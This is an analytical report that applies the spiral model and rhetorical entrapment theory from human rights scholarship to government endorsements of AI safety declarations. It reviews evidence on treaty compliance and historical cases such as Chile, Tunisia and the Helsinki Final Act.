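# The spiral model and state endorsements of AI safety declarations: tactical concessions and rhetorical entrapment

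## How the spiral model says cheap promises come to bind governments

The spiral model is a theory in international relations about how governments that violate human rights sometimes come to respect them. The political scientists Thomas Risse, Stephen Ropp and Kathryn Sikkink published it in 1999 in *The Power of Human Rights*, a book of country studies. Its central idea is that governments under pressure often make promises they think will commit them to little, and that other people then use those promises to push the governments further than they intended.

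The theory is relevant to artificial intelligence because governments have endorsed a series of international declarations on AI safety since 2023, most of which create no legal duty. Human rights law also began with a declaration of this kind, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The UN General Assembly adopted it on 10 December 1948 as a statement of principles, and the delegates noted at the time that it was not a binding treaty. In *The socialization of international human rights norms into domestic practices*, the opening chapter of the book, Risse and Sikkink (1999) start from the Universal Declaration and ask whether its principles have had any effect on how states treat their citizens. The same question applies to the AI declarations, and research on the spiral model offers a way to study it without first settling whether ministers meant what they signed.

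### The five phases

Risse, Ropp and Sikkink looked for a common sequence by comparing five "success stories" of the 1980s (Chile, South Africa, the Philippines, Poland and Czechoslovakia) with six harder cases (Guatemala, Kenya, Uganda, Morocco, Tunisia and Indonesia).

Much of the pressure in that sequence comes from a transnational advocacy network, meaning campaign groups, experts, officials and others in several countries who work together for a shared principle. In 1998, Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink described how such networks get round a government that will not listen. Activists who cannot move their own government send information to allies abroad. The allies publicise it, accuse the government, and lobby democratic states and international organisations, which then press the government from outside. Keck and Sikkink called this pattern a boomerang, since the demand returns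 to the country where it started with more weight behind it. The spiral model links several of these boomerangs together. Each round of outside pressure gives opponents at home a little more freedom to act, which they use to supply information for the next round.

The sequence starts with repression, when an authoritarian government abuses its citizens and few people outside the country know much about it. Severity varied enormously among the cases, from near-genocidal violence in Guatemala to a softer authoritarianism in Tunisia. Risse and Ropp write in *Introduction and overview*, the first chapter of a 2013 sequel, that the cases shared an information vacuum in which opposition groups could hardly convince the leaders that there was anything to deny. This phase tends to be long, and it ends when a network gathers enough evidence to start a campaign.

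In the next phase, denial, campaigners and sympathetic democracies confront the government, and its officials respond with outrage. They reject the norm itself (the shared standard of proper conduct), typically by invoking the principle that states should not interfere in one another's affairs. The domestic opposition is still too weak to mount a serious challenge. Risse and Ropp nonetheless regard this phase as critically important, because officials who issue denials have begun to argue, and any argument makes it possible to influence them later. Continued pressure then moves the government to the next phase, provided it has something to lose.

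In the phase of tactical concessions, a government's leaders try to get critics "off their backs" by releasing a few political prisoners, tolerating some demonstrations or signing a treaty. They believe they are giving up little. But the concessions have an effect the leaders did not want, because domestic groups mobilise quickly and can now point to something the government itself has conceded. Risse and Ropp call this phase "particularly precarious", since the government may respond to the mobilisation with further concessions or with unrelenting repression. If pressure persists at home and abroad, either the government changes its policy or the regime changes.

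In the prescriptive status phase, a government treats the norm as valid, even if it still breaks it. It ratifies the relevant treaties and their optional protocols, changes domestic law, sets up human rights institutions and procedures for individual complaints, and routinely refers to the norm in official business. The last phase, rule-consistent behaviour, is sustained conduct that fits the norm. To reach this phase, local supporters of the norm have to draw on international backing and defeat their domestic opponents over implementation. Risse and Ropp concede that the 1999 book under-specified this last transition.

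Three processes move a state through the model's phases: instrumental adaptation (doing what serves its interests), argumentation, and habitualisation, in which compliance becomes routine. Instrumental adaptation dominates while the state's concessions are tactical. Progress is not automatic, and countries went through the phases at different times and speeds. Even the model's founders accept that ratifying a treaty does not by itself produce compliance.

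### What makes a concession tactical

A tactical concession is a promise or gesture that meets three conditions: it requires little of the government, it is made to relieve pressure, and the government does not yet accept the norm as valid.

A concession requires pressure over conduct that the government wants to continue. A military regime that frees some prisoners, for example, still wants to rule by force. A government concedes nothing when it endorses a rule about something it never planned to do, however warmly it speaks, or when it endorses a text that it wrote itself and invited others to join.

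The officials who make the gesture have to believe that it commits them to little, and the theory depends on their sometimes being wrong.

The government must also not yet accept the norm as valid. This is the hardest mark to establish because it concerns what officials think. Indirect evidence helps, since officials may contest the norm in other forums, or sign and then change no domestic laws.

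A signature alone does not show which phase a government is in. Risse and Ropp list signing treaties among the tactical concessions, and ratifying them among the signs of prescriptive status. They also define commitment as accepting a norm "as valid and binding", which fits poorly with their claim that commitment begins in the tactical phase, when governments do not yet accept the norm. A looser usage avoids this problem by treating commitment as accepting a norm in words or law, whatever the motive, and compliance as behaving as the norm requires. The interesting cases are governments that have committed but have so far not complied.

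### How a government's own words become a trap

In rhetorical entrapment, also called argumentative self-entrapment, people cite a government's earlier words against it until it does something it otherwise would not have done. The most precise account comes from a study of the European Union.

In *The Community Trap* (2001), Schimmelfennig tries to explain why the EU opened accession talks with five Central and Eastern European countries in March 1998. The decision was hard to explain by interests alone. Of the twelve member states at the outset, only Britain, Denmark and Germany had wanted an early and firm commitment to enlargement, and the applicants had very little to bargain with. But they could appeal to decades of European rhetoric about a community open to all liberal democracies on the continent. Schimmelfennig argues that once the applicants and their supporters used this rhetoric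 against the reluctant members, those members could not openly oppose enlargement without damaging their credibility.

Schimmelfennig calls the technique rhetorical action, meaning the strategic use of norm-based arguments. It works on weakly socialised governments, which belong to a community and broadly share its values but pursue their own material interests in any particular decision. Such a government may declare its support for a principle, from conviction or because the declaration is useful, and later find that the principle conflicts with its interests. Another member of the community can then expose the inconsistency in public. Officials who believed in the principle feel ashamed and change course, and those who never believed in it may do the same because they worry about their reputation. Schimmelfennig is explicit that shaming works only if the government has made the earlier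 declaration, which is why a signature that demands little when it is given could matter later.

A trapped government stops resisting openly without having to change what it wants. This separates Schimmelfennig's account from the 1999 version of the spiral model, which heavily emphasized persuasion and learning. Risse has since moved some way toward Schimmelfennig's view. In *Human Rights*, a summary of the revised theory, Risse and Börzel (2012) write that persuasion by the better argument alone is extremely rare in international affairs, and that arguments are mostly mixed with incentives.

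According to Schimmelfennig, governments can also evade a norm by playing it down, reinterpreting it to their advantage, denying that it is relevant to the matter at hand, or bringing up a competing norm that suits them better. But a government that shifts its arguments too freely looks cynical and loses credibility, and a clear, internally consistent standard is hard to evade. The need for clarity makes it harder to entrap governments with diplomatic texts, because negotiators often reach agreement by choosing words that each side can read in its own way.

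Ronald Krebs and Patrick Jackson (2007) go further in setting belief aside. In *Twisting tongues and twisting arms*, they argue that persuasion is a troublesome concept in both theory and method, and propose studying rhetoric as a form of coercion, in which an opponent yields when they have no reply left that the audience would accept. They advise researchers to stop asking about motives, which nobody can observe, and to look at what people say, in what contexts and to which audiences. This approach makes AI declarations easier to study, because official statements are public and ministers' private reasons mostly are not.

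It is less clear how far the mechanism travels. The EU is an unusually dense community with written membership rules and a shared liberal identity, and its members meet constantly. Leuffen, Dimitrova and colleagues (2024), in *Rhetorical action in a liberal international order in crisis*, went back to the theory after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine had revived the question of enlarging the EU and NATO. They found strong support for it. They also warned that politicised issues, competition from populist and non-liberal forces and the wider crisis of the liberal order call for a more careful statement of where it stops working. (Schimmelfennig and Risse both took part in that exchange, so it was not a hostile audit.)

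### Four steps to look for

Entrapment leaves traces, and they can be put in order:

1. The words set a standard clear enough to break. A reader can describe conduct that would violate the text.
2. Someone cites the words back at the government. It may be a campaign group, a member of parliament, another state or a journalist, but the citation has to name the promise and claim a shortfall.
3. The government answers in the norm's terms. It says that it has kept the promise, or will, or has a reason that the promise itself allows for.
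4. The government does something it would not otherwise have done.

This report's grading combines existing ideas to compare the AI cases. The declaration, the public exposure and the constrained reply come from Schimmelfennig, and the change in conduct comes from both him and the spiral model, but none of these scholars ranks cases this way. A case can stop at any step, and only one that reaches the last step counts as entrapment.

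Even a government that falsely claims to have complied is answering in the norm's terms. This still differs from the denial phase, in which officials say that the norm does not apply to them. Silence is hard to classify. Schimmelfennig treats the absence of open opposition as often the best indicator that shaming has worked. That is reasonable for the EU, where governments had to decide together, but where no decision is pending, a silent government may simply not care.

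The change in conduct is the hardest step to prove, because it depends on what the government would have done without the promise. Judging that requires a record of what the government wanted beforehand. For most member states, Schimmelfennig used views on committing to enlargement that dated from before 1993, to keep the influence of later negotiations as small as possible. He then argued that neither their incentives nor their bargaining power had changed enough to explain the outcome. A government that signs a text and then does what it had already announced has kept its promise without being entrapped.

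### When it pays to sign

A toy calculation shows where the trap lies. It is purely illustrative, and the numbers have no source. Let *b* be the benefit of signing (relief from criticism, better standing, a place in the group photograph). Let *c* be the cost of keeping the promise, and *p* the chance, as officials judge it, that others will manage to hold the government to it. A government that weighs only these things signs when

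*b* > *p* × *c*

Suppose a government would gain 10 from signing and lose 100 by keeping the promise, and its officials put the chance of being held to it at 5%. The expected loss is 5, so they sign, expecting a net gain of 5. They would not have signed if they had intended to keep the promise, because the loss of 100 far exceeds the gain of 10.

If a campaign takes up the text and the true chance climbs to 30%, the expected cost rises to 30 and signing brings a net loss of 20. Signing also becomes a net loss if the chance stays at 5% but the cost of the promise rises enough, say because the activity it restricts becomes much more valuable. With *c* at 400, the expected cost is 20, again more than the benefit. Signing breaks even at a chance of 10% with the original cost, or at a cost of 200 with the original chance.

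So a signature entraps, in this simple picture, only if *p* or *c* later rises above what the signer expected, and by enough to use up the benefit. (Bad luck is a separate matter. If 5% was exactly right, about one such promise in twenty will still come due, but officials had allowed for that when they signed.)

When critics demand that a government keep its promise, the government can still break it openly, and it will if the damage to its standing is smaller than *c*, the burden of keeping the promise. The harder a promise is to keep, the more tempting it is to break. If *c* is 400, the threat of damage to the government's standing changes its decision only if that damage would exceed 400.

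The spiral model gives a reason why *p*, the chance that a government is held to its word, might rise after it signs. The concession strengthens the people who will later hold the government to its word, although officials treat *p* as fixed. If no such people exist, or if they do not use the text, *p* stays near zero and governments benefit from signing almost anything. A long list of signatories is therefore weak evidence that any of them expects to be bound.

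### The 2013 revision

*The Persistent Power of Human Rights*, which Risse, Ropp and Sikkink edited in 2013, shifted the focus from why states commit to whether they then comply. Risse and Ropp acknowledge several faults in the original account of the spiral model. It did not specify well enough what moves a state from commitment to compliance, and it assumed that governments were unwilling to comply rather than unable. It also did not examine compliance by powerful states such as the United States and China, or seriously consider that the democracies pressing other states to comply might themselves become violators.

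The revision names four mechanisms that can produce compliance, which Risse and Börzel describe as follows:

- Coercion: courts enforce the rule, or outside powers impose it by force.
- Incentives: others punish violations with sanctions or reward compliance, for instance with aid.
- Persuasion: argument, naming and shaming, or the dominance of a way of talking brings the government round.
- Capacity-building: outsiders help to supply the institutions, training and education that a state lacks.

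Entrapment is mostly a form of persuasion, although the fear of losing standing works much like an incentive. *Social mechanisms to promote international human rights* (2013), a chapter in the same volume, describes the model as compelling "at a high level of generality" but calls for a fuller social theory of why abuses occur and how outsiders might change abusers' behaviour.

The revision also sets out five scope conditions, the circumstances that make it more or less likely that commitment leads to compliance:

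- Regime type: whether the state is democratic or authoritarian.
- Statehood: whether the central authorities can actually enforce their decisions.
- Centralisation: whether those who make the promise also control the conduct it covers.
- Material vulnerability: how much the government stands to lose from outside economic or military pressure.
- Social vulnerability: how much the government cares about its standing with others.

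These conditions affect both the odds of success and which mechanism is likely to work. Risse and Börzel expect courts and shaming to be effective against stable democracies, where respect for rights is already built into institutions. They suspect that sanctions or rewards might backfire there because they seem insulting. They think the opposite may hold for autocracies. Great powers can withstand material pressure that would change a small state's behavior.

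Centralisation is easiest to see with torture. A central government can usually order its soldiers to stop, but in most countries it has much less control over local police. It has even less control when it makes the promise but private firms have to change their behaviour, as happens whenever a government signs a text about AI models built by companies.

Risse and Börzel correct the original model's account of social vulnerability. A government that cares about its reputation is exposed to shaming, but some governments have enough standing to respond with a rival argument. Several Asian governments did this in the debate over "Asian values", as did the United States, for a time, over torture after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In the signing calculation, such a government can keep *p* low even when its critics are loud and the text is clear.

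### The AI texts, by date

These tests apply to promises from late 2023 to the end of 2026. "Frontier AI", a phrase that recurs in those promises, means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

- November 2023: the Bletchley Declaration, from the first AI safety summit, in Britain.
- From March 2024: the UN General Assembly's resolutions on AI, including the one of August 2025 that set up a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue.
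- May 2024: the Seoul texts, which include commitments by companies as well as governments.
- From mid-2024: the British government's promise of binding law for the most powerful models.
- February 2025: the Paris summit statement.
- February 2026: the New Delhi summit declaration.
- Autumn 2026: the Call for Control and the Paris Call.

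## What happened after states signed human rights treaties

Governments have ratified human rights treaties in large numbers since the 1960s, so there is a long record for testing the spiral model. The case studies in the 1999 book show that promises had more effect than the governments making them intended, but only in some countries. The first large statistical studies found little sign of this effect outside full democracies. Later studies found it mainly in states that are neither firmly democratic nor firmly authoritarian.

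### Chile and Tunisia

*The Power of Human Rights* studied the right to life and freedom from torture, mostly by comparing countries in pairs. Chile was one of its successes and Tunisia one of its harder cases. They make a useful comparison because both ratified the UN Convention against Torture in September 1988, a week apart, although the book did not pair them.

Chile's armed forces took power in September 1973 and killed or "disappeared" about 3,000 people over the next sixteen years. Officials at first rejected the accusations, and in 1975 they cancelled a visit by UN investigators that they had agreed to. Over the next three years, General Augusto Pinochet's government made concessions. It released several hundred detainees, dissolved its secret police in 1977 and admitted the UN investigators in 1978. The government gave up little by taking these steps, since a new agency took over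 the secret police's work and torture continued, although disappearances became much rarer.

The Vicariate of Solidarity, a legal aid office that the Catholic Church opened in Santiago in 1976, used its greater freedom to operate to file thousands of petitions asking the courts to produce missing prisoners. Judges turned down nearly all of them, but each petition left a dated record naming a prisoner, and the Vicariate passed what it knew to the UN, foreign governments and the press. Mass protests began in 1983. In October 1988, days after Chile ratified the torture convention, Pinochet lost a plebiscite that his own constitution required. An elected government took office in March 1990, and its truth commission drew heavily on the church's files.

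In Tunisia, Zine El Abidine Ben Ali removed the ageing president in November 1987 and promised the rule of law. His government freed political prisoners, abolished the state security court, limited detention without charge and ratified the torture convention, including its optional procedure for individual complaints. Ben Ali also brought former leaders of the Tunisian League for Human Rights, the country's main rights group, into the cabinet. Between 1990 and 1992, the security forces arrested thousands of suspected Islamists and tortured many of them. Officials answered criticism by citing the treaties they had ratified and the human rights offices they had set up. In 1992 a new law on associations pushed the League into dissolving itself temporarily. Torture remained widespread until the revolution of January 2011.

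Tunisia had formally conceded more than Chile, and faster, but no one there was in a position to use the concessions. The church office in Santiago did not depend on the government for money or its right to exist, and it could keep files for as long as it liked. Some of the Tunisian League's best-known figures joined the government, and the League then lost its legal status.

The rulers who made the concessions did not end torture in either country. Chile's conduct changed most when new rulers took power. The spiral model allows for this, but it makes it hard to judge how much the earlier promises contributed. Chile's economy had also collapsed in 1982, and that alone might have led people to protest.

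### Comparing states that ratified with states that did not

The law professor Oona Hathaway argues in *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002) that all such case studies have this problem, because a single case offers virtually no way to separate the effect of a treaty from that of a new regime, a war or a change in the economy. She therefore compared 166 countries over nearly forty years in five areas: genocide, torture, fair and public trials, civil liberties and the political representation of women. She asked whether states that had joined a treaty did what it required, and then whether they behaved better than expected given their economic development, their wars and how democratic they were.

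States that had ratified generally had better ratings than states that had not, but violations were still common among ratifiers. After accounting for the other factors, Hathaway found no treaty that was reliably associated with better practices and several that seemed to be associated with worse ones. Among full democracies, however, those that ratified tended to have better records. On torture, she wrote in the *Wilson Quarterly* that the average practices of states inside and outside the convention were nearly impossible to tell apart. Its members included Algeria, China, Colombia, Mexico, Peru and Turkey, all with documented records of horrific abuse.

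Her explanation is that a treaty both creates a legal duty and lets a government announce a position. When outside pressure is strong and monitoring is weak, governments get credit for the announcement whether or not they perform the duty. Ratifying can then replace reform, because it relieves the pressure that might have produced reform.

This is close to the reverse of the spiral model. Risse, Ropp and Sikkink expect a tactical concession to strengthen the government's critics, while Hathaway suggests that it may lead some of them to stop pressing for change. She accepts that both effects can occur at once and cancel out. She also allows that a treaty may help later, because activists can cite the public commitment as they push for gradual and grudging improvement. A study that compares ratings soon after ratification would miss much of this later improvement.

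Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, found two opposing effects, which they called a "paradox of empty promises". They compared government repression from 1976 to 1999 with the number of main UN human rights treaties each state had joined and with its links to international civil society, measured by its citizens' memberships in international non-governmental organisations. Governments often ratified treaties as window dressing, and their practices sometimes got worse afterwards. Links to international civil society, by contrast, were associated with less repression. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui argue that the treaties contributed indirectly to this second effect by helping to give human rights a legitimacy that campaigners everywhere could draw on.

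Tunisia and Chile each illustrate one half of the paradox. Tunisia's government used its treaties as a defence, while Chile had an organisation with strong foreign connections and the freedom to use them.

Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui later turned to the most repressive governments in *Justice Lost!* (2007). They noted growing evidence that human rights law works best in stable or consolidating democracies, or where civil society is strong. They found that the worst abusers also ratify treaties frequently, and that ratifying mostly has no effect on them, even many years later. At least for these governments, the idea that treaties need more time to work therefore doesn't fully explain Hathaway's results.

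### The problem of who signs

States choose whether to sign, which complicates all these comparisons. If the states that join a treaty already differ from those that stay out, comparing them partly measures that existing difference. This selection effect can make a treaty look more or less effective than it is.

In a hypothetical group of 100 states, 50 would refrain from torture with or without a treaty. If 40 of those 50 sign, along with 10 of the states that torture, then 80% of the signatories comply and only 20% of the other states do. The treaty has not changed any state's conduct, but the difference in compliance makes it look very effective.

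Now suppose that states that torture are more likely to sign because they are the ones under pressure. Forty of them sign, along with 10 states that don't torture, and the treaty leads 10 of the 40 to stop. Compliance is then 20 out of 50, or 40%, among the signatories and 80% among the states outside the treaty. Comparing these rates makes the treaty look harmful, even though it led a quarter of the torturing states that signed it to stop.

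The best-known dispute over selection concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's rules. Members that accept it promise not to restrict payments for ordinary trade. In 2000 the political scientist Beth Simmons found that governments that had accepted the article were much less likely to impose such restrictions. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that most of this effect came from screening, because governments tended to accept the article once they were already in a position to keep the promise. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared governments that were similar before the commitment, and still found that accepting the article made a difference. The exchange shows that findings can depend heavily on the method, even when violations of a rule are easy to see.

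Researchers have tried several ways to account for differences between states that ratify human rights treaties and states that don't, none fully satisfactory. Hathaway controlled for characteristics she could measure, such as democracy and war, and acknowledged that countries with worse practices might be more inclined to ratify. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui also relied mainly on such controls, which cannot remove unmeasured differences such as a government's private intentions. In 2013, Yonatan Lupu tried to account for intentions indirectly. He used each state's whole record of joining or avoiding treaties to estimate its willingness to make commitments, then compared states with similar estimates. In this comparison, the convention on discrimination against women improved women's rights, while the torture convention and the covenant on civil and political rights had no clear effect.

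### Why partly democratic states changed most

Simmons dealt with selection by first modelling why governments ratify. She looked for influences on ratification that should have no direct effect on how police treat prisoners, such as a country's legal tradition and what its neighbours had signed. She then used these to isolate the effect of the treaty. Her results, reported in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), were considerably more favourable than Hathaway's. She found that ratification, on average, improved respect for civil and political rights, women's rights, children's rights and freedom from torture in detention. The gains were largest in the large, varied group of countries that are neither stable democracies nor stable autocracies.

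Simmons also doubts that most ratifications are cynical. Some governments do gamble that nobody will hold them to a treaty, but she argues that this is unusual. It makes sense only under narrow conditions, such as when information is scarce and an autocrat does not expect to be in office when the consequences arrive.

She explains the middle group by looking at the people who would benefit from a right. They campaign or go to court when the expected gain, roughly the value of winning multiplied by the chance of winning, is worth the effort. People in a stable autocracy would gain a great deal from the right but have only a tiny chance of winning it, while people in a stable democracy have a good chance but already enjoy most of what the treaty offers.

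As an invented example, suppose a campaign takes 1 unit of effort. If winning is worth 10 in an autocracy and the chance is 2%, the expected gain is 0.2. If winning is worth 1 in a democracy and the chance is 60%, the expected gain is 0.6. In a partly democratic state, winning might be worth 6 and the chance might be 30%, so the expected gain is 1.8, and this is the only case where it exceeds the effort. A treaty raises the chance of winning by giving lawyers grounds to argue in court and by putting an issue on the agenda that the government would have left alone.

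This fits poorly with Hathaway's finding that treaties do best in full democracies. The two may be measuring different things. A stable democracy that ratifies is likely to have a good record afterwards, which produces a favourable association, but it may have had much the same record before. Simmons's design is better at separating the two, so her answer is the stronger evidence about what treaties change. (It depends, of course, on her instruments being as unrelated to police conduct as she needs them to be.)

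*From ratification to compliance* (2013), Simmons's chapter in the sequel, compares the spiral model's assumptions and causal claims with a decade of statistical work, which can show whether a pattern found in a few countries holds more widely. Her own findings support the model on one important point, that a commitment matters because people inside the country take it up. They give less weight to pressure from abroad, the outside half of the boomerang. Her 2009 book puts the people with a stake in a right ahead of the UN and foreign governments, whereas the 1999 model needs foreign pressure to start the process.

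### Stricter monitors and worse-looking records

Most of the discouraging results rest on scores that researchers derive from the annual reports of Amnesty International and the US State Department. Those scores barely improved over several decades, even as treaties and democracies multiplied. Fariss (2014), in *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time*, argues that the scores are flat because the monitors became stricter. They looked harder and in more places, and counted more kinds of acts as abuse. Moore, in *The Trajectory of Public Opinion about Torture*, writes that after governments under pressure cut back their most egregious abuses, monitors moved on to lesser ones that were just as illegal.

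Suppose a government tortures 1,000 people a year and monitors uncover 10% of cases, so they report 100 victims. Twenty years later it tortures 500 people a year, but monitors uncover 30% of cases and report 150 victims. Reported victims have risen by 50% even though the actual number has halved.

The error also affects comparisons between states inside and outside a treaty. Ratifications accumulate over time, so a country's years inside a treaty tend to be later than its years outside it, and monitors score later years more strictly. A treaty that had no effect would then appear to make conduct worse, and one that improved conduct somewhat could appear to have no effect.

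Fariss estimates a government's respect for rights, which nobody observes directly, from several indicators. Some are scores based on annual reports, and he allows the standard behind these to change from year to year. Others are records of mass killings and similar events. Researchers revise these records as evidence comes to light, so he assumes their standard stays fixed and uses them to anchor the rest. With this correction, his estimates show that respect for human rights improves over time and that it is positively related to ratifying the torture convention, contrary to the earlier studies.

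David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov objected in 2018 that the data on killings produced nearly all of the model's upward trend. They replaced the indicators for more common abuses, such as torture and political imprisonment, with random numbers, ran the model again and got the same trend. When they gave every indicator similar weight, the trend disappeared. In an appendix to his reply, Fariss wrote that their critique contained many factual errors and offered little evidence that rights were not improving or that the standard was not changing.

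Later work supports part of his case. In *The Right Accounting of Wrongs* (2023), Daniel Arnon, Peter Haschke and Baekkwan Park used machine learning to look for drift in the scores and ran an experiment on the people who assign them. They found that the scores had drifted because of how monitors gather and write up information, and that the coders were consistent. This makes a changing standard more plausible, but it does not settle how large the correction should be. The random-number test remains a serious worry for anyone using the corrected data to study torture in particular, since a fall in massacres may be weak evidence of what happens in police stations.

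The correction weakens the most surprising early finding, that treaties make human rights practices worse. It does not show that treaties improve them, because a positive association in the corrected data can still arise if states with better practices are more willing to sign.

### China and the United States

China is one of two great powers that have been particularly difficult cases for the spiral model. It ratified the torture convention in October 1988, within weeks of Chile and Tunisia. In *Human rights, transnational actors and the Chinese government*, Fleay (2006) follows the Chinese government from the "anti-rightist" campaign of 1957 to the end of 2003. She concludes that the model explains many of the changes in that period, and that by the end of it many of the responses on both sides belonged to the phase of tactical concessions. The government had once refused to discuss human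 rights, but by then it had published its own papers on them, held dialogues with other governments and signed the two main UN covenants. It ratified the covenant on economic and social rights in 2001. It signed the covenant on civil and political rights in 1998 but had still not ratified it two decades later.

Fleay's main criticism is that the model covers how norms affect the target state but not how the target state affects the norms or the network promoting them. During the 1990s, Chinese diplomats repeatedly used a procedural motion at the UN Commission on Human Rights to stop critical resolutions from coming to a vote. They also offered Western governments private talks on human rights, and in 1998 the European Union decided not to sponsor a resolution. Besides estimating the chance of being held to its word, as in the signing calculation, China lowered that chance by weakening the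 forum where others might have held it to its word.

The United States poses the opposite problem because it had already accepted the norm in law. It ratified the torture convention in 1994 and made torture committed abroad a federal crime. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's 2014 report, the CIA nevertheless held at least 119 people in secret after the September 2001 attacks and subjected at least 39 of them to what the agency called enhanced interrogation, including waterboarding for some. In *The United States and Torture*, Sikkink (2013) asked whether the spiral model works for such a country.

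Justice Department lawyers redefined torture in a memorandum of August 2002, which held that physical pain counted as torture only if it was as severe as the pain of organ failure or death. Officials never said that torture was acceptable. They used the evasion by reinterpretation that Schimmelfennig describes, and it worked for about two years, while the memorandum was secret. The department withdrew the memorandum after it leaked in June 2004. Congress banned cruel treatment of detainees in 2005, and in 2006 the Supreme Court ruled that a basic protection of the Geneva Conventions covered prisoners from al-Qaeda. President Obama restricted interrogators to the army's published methods in January 2009, and Congress wrote that limit into law in 2015. Prosecutors charged none of the senior officials who had approved the interrogation programme.

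Having the norm in law did not stop the government from breaking it when the perceived stakes rose, but it gave judges and legislators something to enforce once they knew what was happening. Most of the effective pressure came from inside the country. Secrecy mattered a great deal because, while the public did not know what the programme involved, nobody outside it could compare the government's conduct with its promise.

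### How often words became conduct

In the 1999 model, tactical concessions are an unstable stage, but work collected in the 2013 volume found that many states stay there, as Tunisia did for more than two decades. A government can remain at this stage if its concessions satisfy enough foreign critics and it keeps control of the domestic groups that might exploit those concessions. It may gain from staying, because each new treaty, dialogue or human rights office brings a little more credit. Autocracies and states with little to fear from outside pressure are best able to do this. Some other governments stall only because they cannot control their own police.

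No study gives a usable percentage of states that went from tactical concessions to sustained compliance. The 1999 book counts five successes among its eleven countries, but its editors chose those five knowing that they had succeeded, so the proportion can't be used as a success rate. The statistical studies estimate average effects on scores, which don't show how many governments changed course.

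The evidence supports a rough ranking of types of state by how much they changed after ratifying. The worst abusers rarely changed, and stable autocracies changed little. Stable democracies mostly kept their promises, but often because the treaties required little beyond what they were already doing. Conduct improved most clearly in partly democratic states where courts could rule against the government and organisations were free to bring cases.

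If we know only that a government has ratified a human rights treaty, the safest forecast is that the treaty will change its conduct little. The initial forecast for an AI declaration should assume even less change. The treaties in these studies are legally binding, and most require states to report to a committee of experts, which gives critics a regular occasion to cite the promise. Most of the AI texts are not binding and require no such reports. But a promise can be effective without legal force, as with the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, which was not a treaty but was one of the most effective human rights promises of the Cold War.

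## Two cases in which governments were held to their words

The closest precedents for the AI declarations are texts that had no legal force when governments endorsed them. Thirty-five states signed the Helsinki Final Act in 1975, and critics of the Soviet bloc quoted it for the next fourteen years. In February 2007 Britain endorsed a declaration against some cluster munitions, and fifteen months later it gave up weapons it had wanted to keep. The British case is better evidence of entrapment, although Helsinki is much more famous.

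### What the Soviet Union wanted at Helsinki

The political scientist Daniel Thomas argues in *The Helsinki Effect* (2001) that the human rights norms in the Final Act contributed directly to the end of communist rule in Eastern Europe. If he is right, the Soviet Union badly misjudged an agreement it had worked for years to get.

Soviet leaders had called for a European security conference since 1954. They wanted Western governments to accept the frontiers that the Second World War had left in Eastern Europe, and they hoped for more trade. The Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe opened in 1973, and the leaders of the United States, Canada and 33 European states signed its Final Act on 1 August 1975. According to Macmillan's *Human Rights Under the Helsinki Accords*, a textbook extract, East bloc leaders were pleased that the West had at last accepted those frontiers, and agreed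 in turn to recognise a long list of rights. (They got slightly less than they wanted. The text called frontiers inviolable but let states change them by peaceful agreement, which kept German reunification possible.)

The main promise on rights was the seventh of ten principles. The signatories promised to respect freedom of thought, conscience, religion or belief, and confirmed "the right of the individual to know and act upon his rights". A separate chapter covered practical matters such as reuniting families, marriages between citizens of different states and working conditions for journalists. Its wording was cautious, but outsiders could check conduct against it fairly easily, for example by finding out whether a particular person had received an exit visa.

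The sixth principle seemed to protect Moscow because it ruled out intervention in another state's internal affairs. A reviewer of *The Helsinki Effect* recalls a widespread assumption that non-intervention would prevail if it conflicted with the principle on human rights. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, wrote in his memoirs that several members of the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, had serious doubts about the human rights provisions. The foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, reassured them that the government would still decide for itself how to apply them. In the signing calculation, Gromyko put the chance of being held to the promise close to zero.

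He had reason to, since no court could enforce the text. But the signatories had also promised to publish it, and they did. *Pravda*, the Communist Party's newspaper, printed it in full. World History Commons, a teaching archive, links this domestic publication to the petitions that followed, in which citizens across Eastern Europe asked for the rights their governments had just announced.

### The Moscow Helsinki Group and Charter 77

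In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and ten other Soviet citizens formed what became known as the Moscow Helsinki Group to promote the fulfilment of the Helsinki agreement. They invited people to send them written complaints about breaches of its human rights provisions. They typed up reports on political prisoners, divided families and persecuted believers, and sent them to the Soviet leadership and to other governments that had signed the agreement. Orlov presented this work as helping to carry out official policy. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, had signed the text himself, so officials could not easily call its contents anti-Soviet. Similar groups appeared in Ukraine, Lithuania, Georgia and Armenia within a year.

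People abroad read their reports. The US Congress set up a commission in 1976 to monitor compliance with the Final Act, and in 1978 a group of Americans founded Helsinki Watch, which later grew into Human Rights Watch. This is the boomerang pattern that Keck and Sikkink described, except that foreign governments could now cite a promise made to them as well as a general principle.

In Czechoslovakia, about 240 people signed Charter 77, a declaration dated 1 January 1977. They began by noting that the government had signed the two main UN human rights covenants in 1968, confirmed them at Helsinki, brought them into force in 1976 and recently printed them in its official collection of laws. They then compared individual rights, such as free expression and the right to leave the country, with what officials did. They added that a conference in Belgrade would review the Helsinki promises later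 that year. The signatories could cite binding treaties as well as the non-binding Helsinki promises, so Charter 77 is not a pure example of a non-binding text's influence.

Neither government changed course. The Soviet authorities arrested Orlov in February 1977, and a court later sentenced him to seven years in a labour camp and five in internal exile. By September 1982 so few members of the Moscow group remained free that they announced the end of its work. In Czechoslovakia, signatories lost their jobs, and the philosopher Jan Patočka, one of the Charter's first three spokesmen, died in March 1977 after long police interrogations. Another spokesman, the playwright Václav Havel, was sentenced in 1979 to four and a half years in prison.

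### Belgrade, Madrid and Vienna

The signatories had agreed at Helsinki to meet again to discuss how they were carrying out the Final Act, and delegates used the jailed monitors' reports at these meetings.

The first meeting, in Belgrade, ran from October 1977 to March 1978. The American delegate, Arthur Goldberg, raised individual cases, which made some allies uncomfortable. Soviet delegates objected that he was interfering in their internal affairs, but they also criticised unemployment and racial discrimination in the United States. This criticism undercut their objection, because it treated another country's record on rights as a proper subject for discussion. The closing document, which needed everyone's consent, contained nothing on human rights, and its most useful provision set a date for the next meeting.

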